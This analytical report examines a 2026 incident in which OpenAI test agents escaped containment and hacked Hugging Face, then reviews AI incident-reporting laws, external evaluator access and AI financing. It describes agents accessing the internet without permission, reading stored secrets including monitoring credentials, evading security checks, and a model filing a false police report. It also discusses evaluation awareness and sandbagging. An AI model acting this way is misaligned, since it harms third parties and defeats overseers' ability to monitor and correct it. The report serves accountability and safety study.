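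Vectra AI, a security company, relays the criticism that running a hacking test with safeguards off, in an environment the models could escape, was more a failure of process than a story about AI capability. It adds that detection worked, because OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity independently. That is generous to OpenAI, whose decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

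OpenAI's results partly support this view. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so ordinary precautions might have prevented most of the trouble. But a misconfigured server does not explain why similar behaviour became more common during training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and the evidence fits that description better than a failure of alignment or security alone.

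On either reading, staff had evidence that the test environment was not containing the agents, and the tests continued.

### Why the signs did not stop the tests

The decision of 27 June resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, since staff saw behaviour that the test did not allow and accepted it as part of the test. The rest of the incident fits less well, because the engineers Vaughan studied got used to seeing damaged seals over many flights, whereas the warning signs at OpenAI came within about six weeks and did not all reach the same people. The Madoff case is closer, because there too one team did not know what another had found.

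The response to the outage matches one of Turner's patterns, in which a familiar problem distracts people from the real one. Responders found a compromised server and, as security teams normally do, treated it as the problem, but the agents that had compromised it resumed work two days later.

Washington Mutual's regulator did little with the evidence its own examiners had. In the July 2026 incident, the company was the first to discount the warning signs, and regulators had none to consider until 16 July. It is also unclear whether any reporting law covered a model used only internally.

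### Admissions, inquiries and lawsuits

Sabin reported that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena to examine whether OpenAI's safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, as reports emerged of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

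*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier, has also served a subpoena. California had approved the same restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). So California had some power over OpenAI's security before July, but no known access to the alerts.

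In November four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They allege further incidents in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), including one in which an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health database without authorisation and another in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

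California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

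No court has yet tested these allegations. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was and how many had set off an alert beforehand.

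## What frontier AI companies must tell regulators

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the agents' message board in May 2026 or the security alert in June. California's rules on reporting AI incidents had applied since January and covered models used only internally. But they require reports of very few kinds of incident, most involving death, injury or enormous damage. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary commitments, and the European Union's duties generally start when a company puts a model on the market.

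### State and European rules

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A handful of models exceed that threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

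| Rule | Who it covers | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers above the computing threshold | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, for models developed or operated at least partly in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
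| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

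California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

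The company writes all these documents itself, and no official has to approve the framework or test the model. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

The law also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares from its definition of property damage. It covers harm that AI systems cause, so a developer close to bankruptcy would not have to report its financial trouble.

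New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and release reports as identical. New York adds a registration scheme, which California lacks, and exempts universities (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)). New York's new office can also write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

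The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which auditors of private companies such as FTX normally do not do.

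The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. So few companies need these audits that an auditor that upset one of them could lose much of its business. Coffee identified the same problem in the mortgage market. The audit also covers compliance with the law, not whether a model is dangerous, so a company could pass by writing a weak framework and following it.

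The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them at its offices and restrict note-taking. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report, and the state can request the report only with the same redactions. If a company removed an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, officials would have to rely on the company's description of what it had removed.

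Large developers will also split the cost of running the Illinois scheme. As with Washington Mutual's fees to its regulator, this raises the worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. But a bank could switch regulators and take its fees with it, while an AI company would have to stop developing or operating its models in Illinois to avoid paying.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, including reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious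 cybersecurity breach.

The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

### The federal position

No federal law requires frontier AI companies to report incidents or publish risk assessments. The government has relied on agreements instead. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order the next month directed federal agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to make computer systems more secure (EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026)).

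In late September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers how companies check themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits include external ones and that the White House has considered making the commitments binding. Unless it does, a company that breaks them faces no penalty under the accord. The company might still be penalized in California if it publicly claimed to be keeping them, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk.

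The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The plan was still a proposal in July. If Congress adopted it without replacing the states' requirements, federal law would override SB 53, and incident reporting in the United States would become voluntary again.

### Would the May and June signs have counted?

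SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, one following unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and the other following loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The signs in May and June involved none of these three.

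The last kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It requires no injury or damage, and it excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring out such deception.

In May the agents were in training, so that exclusion would not have applied. But leaving notes on a shared service and reaching the internet without permission are not clearly deception. The case is stronger for July. The Next Web reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. It also reports that the outside reviewers found the agents had evaded automated security checks. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test, though the test was not meant to measure whether agents would attack OpenAI.

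According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California decided that even the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. If so, the earlier signs almost certainly did too.

| Rule | Does it reach an internal-only model? | Would the May and June signs have been reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for incident reports and risk summaries, but not for public release reports | Almost certainly not |
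| New York RAISE Act | Probably, as in California | Not yet in force, and probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as in California | Not yet in force, and probably not |
| EU AI Act | Generally not until the company places it on the market | Probably not |
| White House accord | It creates no legal duty | No |

The American laws apply to models used only inside a company because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. California's incident form must record whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's prototype was therefore covered if its training passed the threshold, which seems likely. Regulators could also have learned of the incident through the confidential summaries, but a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and the law doesn't require a summary to mention security alerts. The summaries are also exempt from public records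 requests.

The EU has a different gap because, as The Next Web points out, the Act's incident duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in and is available to the public, so OpenAI may have had to report that model's role if the incident was serious enough. An internal team's observation in May would probably not have met the EU's test, which concerns actual harm such as injury or serious damage to property.

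Shorter reporting deadlines make little difference if the event is not reportable. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have required OpenAI to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day rule, the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after that first compromise.

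Even an early report might not have stopped the tests. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review reports and pass them to other authorities, but gives it no power to halt anything. The main benefit might have been that someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and why the test was continuing.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, whose definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways nobody had requested, if this clearly increased the risk of grave harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now says Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, according to Pho. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

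When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the break-in on a lack of safeguards (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). The state is seeking penalties under its long-standing law against unfair business practices, which allows it to act after harm has occurred but does not require companies to report near misses.

### What companies publish

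The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what AI developers tell the public. It scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as its training data, computing power, risks and how people use it. A company earns a point for each item it discloses adequately.

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. In the December edition IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Part of the fall came from the researchers revising their questions and adding low-scoring companies such as xAI. But Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 and OpenAI's from 49, and the researchers concluded that companies had become less open.

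SB 53 took effect a month after that edition, so the scores mostly show what companies published before American law required anything. The scores are a limited guide to danger because companies get credit for publishing information even if it is false, and a company could score well while its internal-only models escaped their test environments. IBM's lead shows that secrecy is partly a choice, although IBM does not compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets worth protecting.

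Legal duties do not guarantee publication either. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitment to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, this is the kind of discrepancy that was most informative at Theranos and FTX. Outsiders found it by comparing OpenAI's website with its commitment, which they could do only because OpenAI had published the commitment.

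### What outsiders can test

Theranos lied about what its product could do, but a frontier AI company would struggle to keep up a similar lie about a model it sells. Anyone with an account can give the model programming tasks or exam questions and compare the results with the company's figures. Customers also notice quickly when a model cannot do their work. Outsiders could have tested Theranos too, but they needed volunteers and blood samples.

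Claims about safety are much harder to check. A customer cannot see whether a company's monitors read a model's reasoning during training, whether the company rewarded the model for cheating, or what an internal-only model did last week. Outsiders can attack a released model's safeguards and publish the attacks that work, which may disprove a claim that the safeguards are reliable. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence, because even if 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, and someone with a better method may succeed much more often.

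Tests of a public product can also mislead people about how the same model behaves in other settings. The instructions and software around OpenAI's public products made attacks on infrastructure much rarer. A customer testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June could therefore have found it well behaved and learned almost nothing about how it would act in a hacking test without those protections.

An AI company can have an impressive, thoroughly tested product and still be wrong, or dishonest, about its safety. The main question about Theranos was whether its blood test worked, but showing that an AI model works doesn't settle the main questions about its safety. Those questions may become more urgent as models become more capable.

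### The case against more disclosure

A full account of how agents escaped a test environment might show criminals which weaknesses to look for, and a description of a safeguard might show them how to avoid it. California's legislature gave this reason for keeping incident reports out of public records, adding that disclosure could compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep reports from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from officials who would keep them confidential. Government files can leak too, which is a reason to limit who sees them.

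Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. A detailed account of how a company trained a model could save a rival months of work, and some rivals are outside the reach of American law. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason, but the company must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Theranos also invoked trade secrets, and outsiders could not tell whether its claim was legitimate. Letting an official compare the redacted version with the original would solve most of that problem, but the state laws do not clearly provide for it.

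The cost of compliance is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which spend far more on computing power than they would on reports. It could matter more as smaller companies pass the computing threshold, although those with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of the duties. Different state deadlines and forms add work without adding much safety. The stronger law that OpenAI has requested could be a good one even if, as critics may suspect, it would burden OpenAI's competitors.

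*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that writing detailed rules too early could lock in ineffective policies, while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. It favours letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. This requires officials with the skill and access to do so, and the report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the companies' reports.

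The most serious practical objection is false alarms. If companies had to report every alert, a state office could receive more than it could read, as the SEC did with its tips. Companies might also look less hard for problems if finding one created a legal duty and a possible lawsuit. A narrower rule could require reports only of confirmed cases in which a model gained access its developer had not authorised, and protect companies that reported promptly from penalties for the report itself. The May discovery would have been reportable under this rule, because an internal team had confirmed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

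## What outside evaluators can see inside AI companies

State officials will mostly read what AI companies write about themselves. Since 2025, though, some companies have also shown unpublished evidence to outside evaluators. The evaluators need the company's permission to see it, and they can't always publish what they see. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good example because METR has done several and described the terms of each.

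### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic reported on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the models were unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide their actions and were unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

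METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tested that argument. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, samples of test data and interviews with key staff. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was probably overconfident in its ability to detect bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, because a model might act on such intentions without writing about them.

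Anthropic's redactions in this pilot were small and covered technical details such as how it filtered training data. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between competition and openness.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR said Anthropic had addressed some of the issues between the two versions. Reviews are meant to prompt such fixes, but a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether Anthropic improved its report or persuaded METR to drop its objections.

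In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated research completely, and that Anthropic had not addressed this possibility. In May 2026 METR published both its original review and an updated one, and told readers to rely on the original.

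METR still thought the conclusion was right. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A verdict of "risk is low" would not have shown readers whether the argument behind it was sound. That matters for the next model, because Anthropic might use the same kind of survey when the risk is no longer low.

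METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was less thorough than some of its other work for Anthropic. METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model before its release in September, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

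In its most detailed review, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better one, risks could grow faster than outsiders expect. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

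At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work. The OTS spent over 31,000 hours on Washington Mutual in 2007 and still acted too late, so hours alone are a poor measure of scrutiny. But METR could not have checked much of the company in 1,100 hours.

METR saw scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In October, while the work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

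Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They attributed roughly 80% of it to AI but were very unsure of that figure.

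The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These figures alone are consistent with Anthropic having barely sped up or having nearly tripled its pace. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before October 2025, which would make the later improvement look larger. METR based its firmer view on evidence it could not publish.

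METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the redacted information included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of forecasts and what might slow progress down. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

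That reason is plausible, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could make things worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the details commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

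The redactions grew between 2025 and 2026, but so did METR's access. The pilot concerned the behaviour of models already on sale, while the November assessment concerned how quickly Anthropic could build new ones, which is much more valuable information to competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a spring 2026 review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. A company that showed its evaluators less would have less to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness.

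### What the August report left out

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones because it worked inside the company. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa.

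METR also had the private version. Brinsa reports that it put Anthropic's central estimate at just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the company was well short of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The omission was far smaller than the deception at Theranos, where Holmes and Balwani gave investors false figures. But an outsider could not have noticed it, and METR's account came out nearly 12 weeks after the report.

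METR (2026) reviewed the August report's section on automated research and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The low risk in July gives little reassurance about later models. The missing detail was about how close the company was to its own threshold.

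### OpenAI's four assessors

After Anthropic promised to let in independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give outsiders "employee level" access too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots are much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

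METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

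Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these terms with those of METR's November assessment.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks, to the end of October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
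| Main access | Internal data and interviews | A few models, with their reasoning, and records of tests and training |
| Requests for more access | Anthropic could decline them | OpenAI decides |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
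| Internal-only models | METR's published results included them | Transluce cannot publish results about them |

The last restriction is serious because an internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another such model, it could not tell the public. But it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on them, whereas Theranos's directors had no independent source to tell them about the Edison's failures.

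Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation could keep out rumours, and it would put OpenAI's name to the facts it confirmed. But OpenAI might not want to confirm evidence from an employee who contradicts the company's account. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

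Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the four good choices but agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. The pilots are too recent to have produced findings, but METR has already completed shorter visits. In 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

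### Four levels of assurance

Two assessments can both be "independent" and justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the difference. Its 48 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have a stake in a larger role for auditors but also know the practical limits of auditing.

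| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
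| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's May review fits AAL-1. Its November assessment went further, since METR could question staff and examine data about unreleased models. But it did not fully reach AAL-2, because it answered one question about Anthropic and depended on records that Anthropic supplied.

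Transluce's pilot also falls between the first two levels, probably closer to AAL-1 because it is short and focuses on one set of tests. Apollo's is closer to AAL-2 because it will follow models through training, testing and internal use. The four OpenAI pilots together cover more of the company than any one of them, but only if someone combines their findings. The SEC lacked that coordination when two of its teams examined Madoff without knowing about each other.

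None of these arrangements could rule out deception by a determined company. The SEC's staff got the share depository's records from Madoff himself instead of from the depository, which could have shown them that the shares did not exist. Evaluators have few comparable sources outside the AI company they are evaluating. A cloud provider, for example, could confirm how much computing power a developer had used, but probably not what for.

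### What changed since the rating agencies

The most obvious improvement is that neither METR nor Transluce took a fee for this work, whereas banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and FTX paid its auditors. METR does not seem to need a fee, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Evaluators can have other ties to the companies. AI companies give METR free use of their models for its research and engineering. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer there, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire did not want to accept. He thinks Goodfire's pilot looks more like contract work, since the pilot's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

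Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want other ways of paying for audits. A few well-funded nonprofits can do evaluations for free, but that probably wouldn't work for an industry in which dozens of companies need regular audits.

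The evaluators also have a wider view than FTX's auditors, each of whom saw one part of the group. METR and Apollo can examine how a company trains and uses models the public has never seen. But each pilot covers a limited subject, and none of the four at OpenAI focuses mainly on how staff decide what to do with an alert, the kind of decision that kept the hacking test running on 27 June.

Companies still control whether an evaluation happens. Midway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. CMS could require Theranos to show its quality-control records, but METR could not require anything of Anthropic. The Illinois law will make some audits compulsory from 2028, though companies will still choose the auditor.

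The right to report refusals partly makes up for evaluators' limited access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and METR could say where redactions mattered. Investors in FTX would have learned a lot from a list of the records its auditors had requested and not received. But such a list is useful only if readers treat a refusal as a warning sign, and companies can often give a good reason for refusing.

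When an AI company controls what an evaluator can publish, readers are in a similar position to investors who bought triple-A securities. They get a conclusion from an expert who has seen the evidence, but they cannot check it themselves. METR is more open than the rating agencies were, since it publishes its range of uncertainty and says how it could be wrong. But the agencies had also seen much of the relevant data, and investors still could not tell when commercial pressure was affecting the ratings.

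The company also chooses its evaluator, and OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team on the reasonable grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Evaluators may face more pressure from the small number of companies worth evaluating than from any one rejection. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that loses access to Anthropic or OpenAI cannot replace it with an ordinary software company, just as a rating agency in 2006 could not easily replace one of the few big banks.

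### When a model behaves differently under test

Financial auditors compare accounts with written standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company's good scores may show only that its model learned in training to do well on the test.

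A company may tidy its books before an audit, but the entries do not change when the auditor reads them, whereas an AI model may respond to signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives it as one reason why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Apollo also points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier, during development.

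Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use, and a test catches 90% of those models without ever failing a good one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of misbehaving. If the bad models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes has about a 6% chance of misbehaving, even though the test looks the same to the evaluator.

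A model might also secretly hold back on some subjects, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report listed sandbagging on safety research as one of nine risks. Anthropic thought a model would rarely gain by hiding its abilities, because looking unreliable would get it less work and fewer chances to do harm. METR disagreed, arguing that a model with bad intentions could hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity, or mislead researchers about longer-term trends.

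Anthropic also argued that it had trained Opus 4 intensively to perform reliably, which would make sandbagging difficult. METR replied that the report gave too little detail to show this. If the training used mostly short tasks, a model might still be able to hold back on long ones. METR considered both points minor and very unlikely to change its conclusion about Opus 4. They could matter more for the much more capable models that have followed.

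Sandbagging could affect evaluators' own work, because they use AI models to do it. METR used Anthropic's models to analyse the data for its November assessment, though that does not mean the models deliberately underperformed. An evaluator who relies on a model to look for problems would need to check its work, much as an auditor would not let a client's accountant choose which invoices to examine.

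Anyone with access to a released model could give it the same task twice, described once as safety research and once as ordinary programming, and compare the results. A difference in the results would not prove that the model was holding back on purpose, since the description might change how it understood the task. Finding out when the difference began would be harder, because an evaluator would have to test versions of the model saved during training. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes access to some of those versions.

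## Money and control at AI companies

An outside evaluator can tell an AI company that a model looks dangerous, but the company's leaders decide whether to stop work on it, and stopping costs money. Wells Fargo faced a similar choice before 2007 and lost business by refusing to offer option ARMs. At AI companies, a check on the incentive to continue could come from investors who doubt the spending will pay off, directors who can overrule founders, or safety rules that apply even when they are expensive.

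### Circular deals

Most AI developers need far more computing power than they can pay for out of sales, and some of the money comes from their suppliers. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Such deals are the most prominent link between AI developers, chipmakers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies), according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a June report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks.

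Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer. The developer spends all of it on the cloud company's computing power, which costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cash columns are running totals.

| Step | Cloud company's cash | Developer's cash | What the cloud company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion | A stake worth $10 billion |
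| Developer buys computing power | $0 | $0 | $10 billion of revenue |
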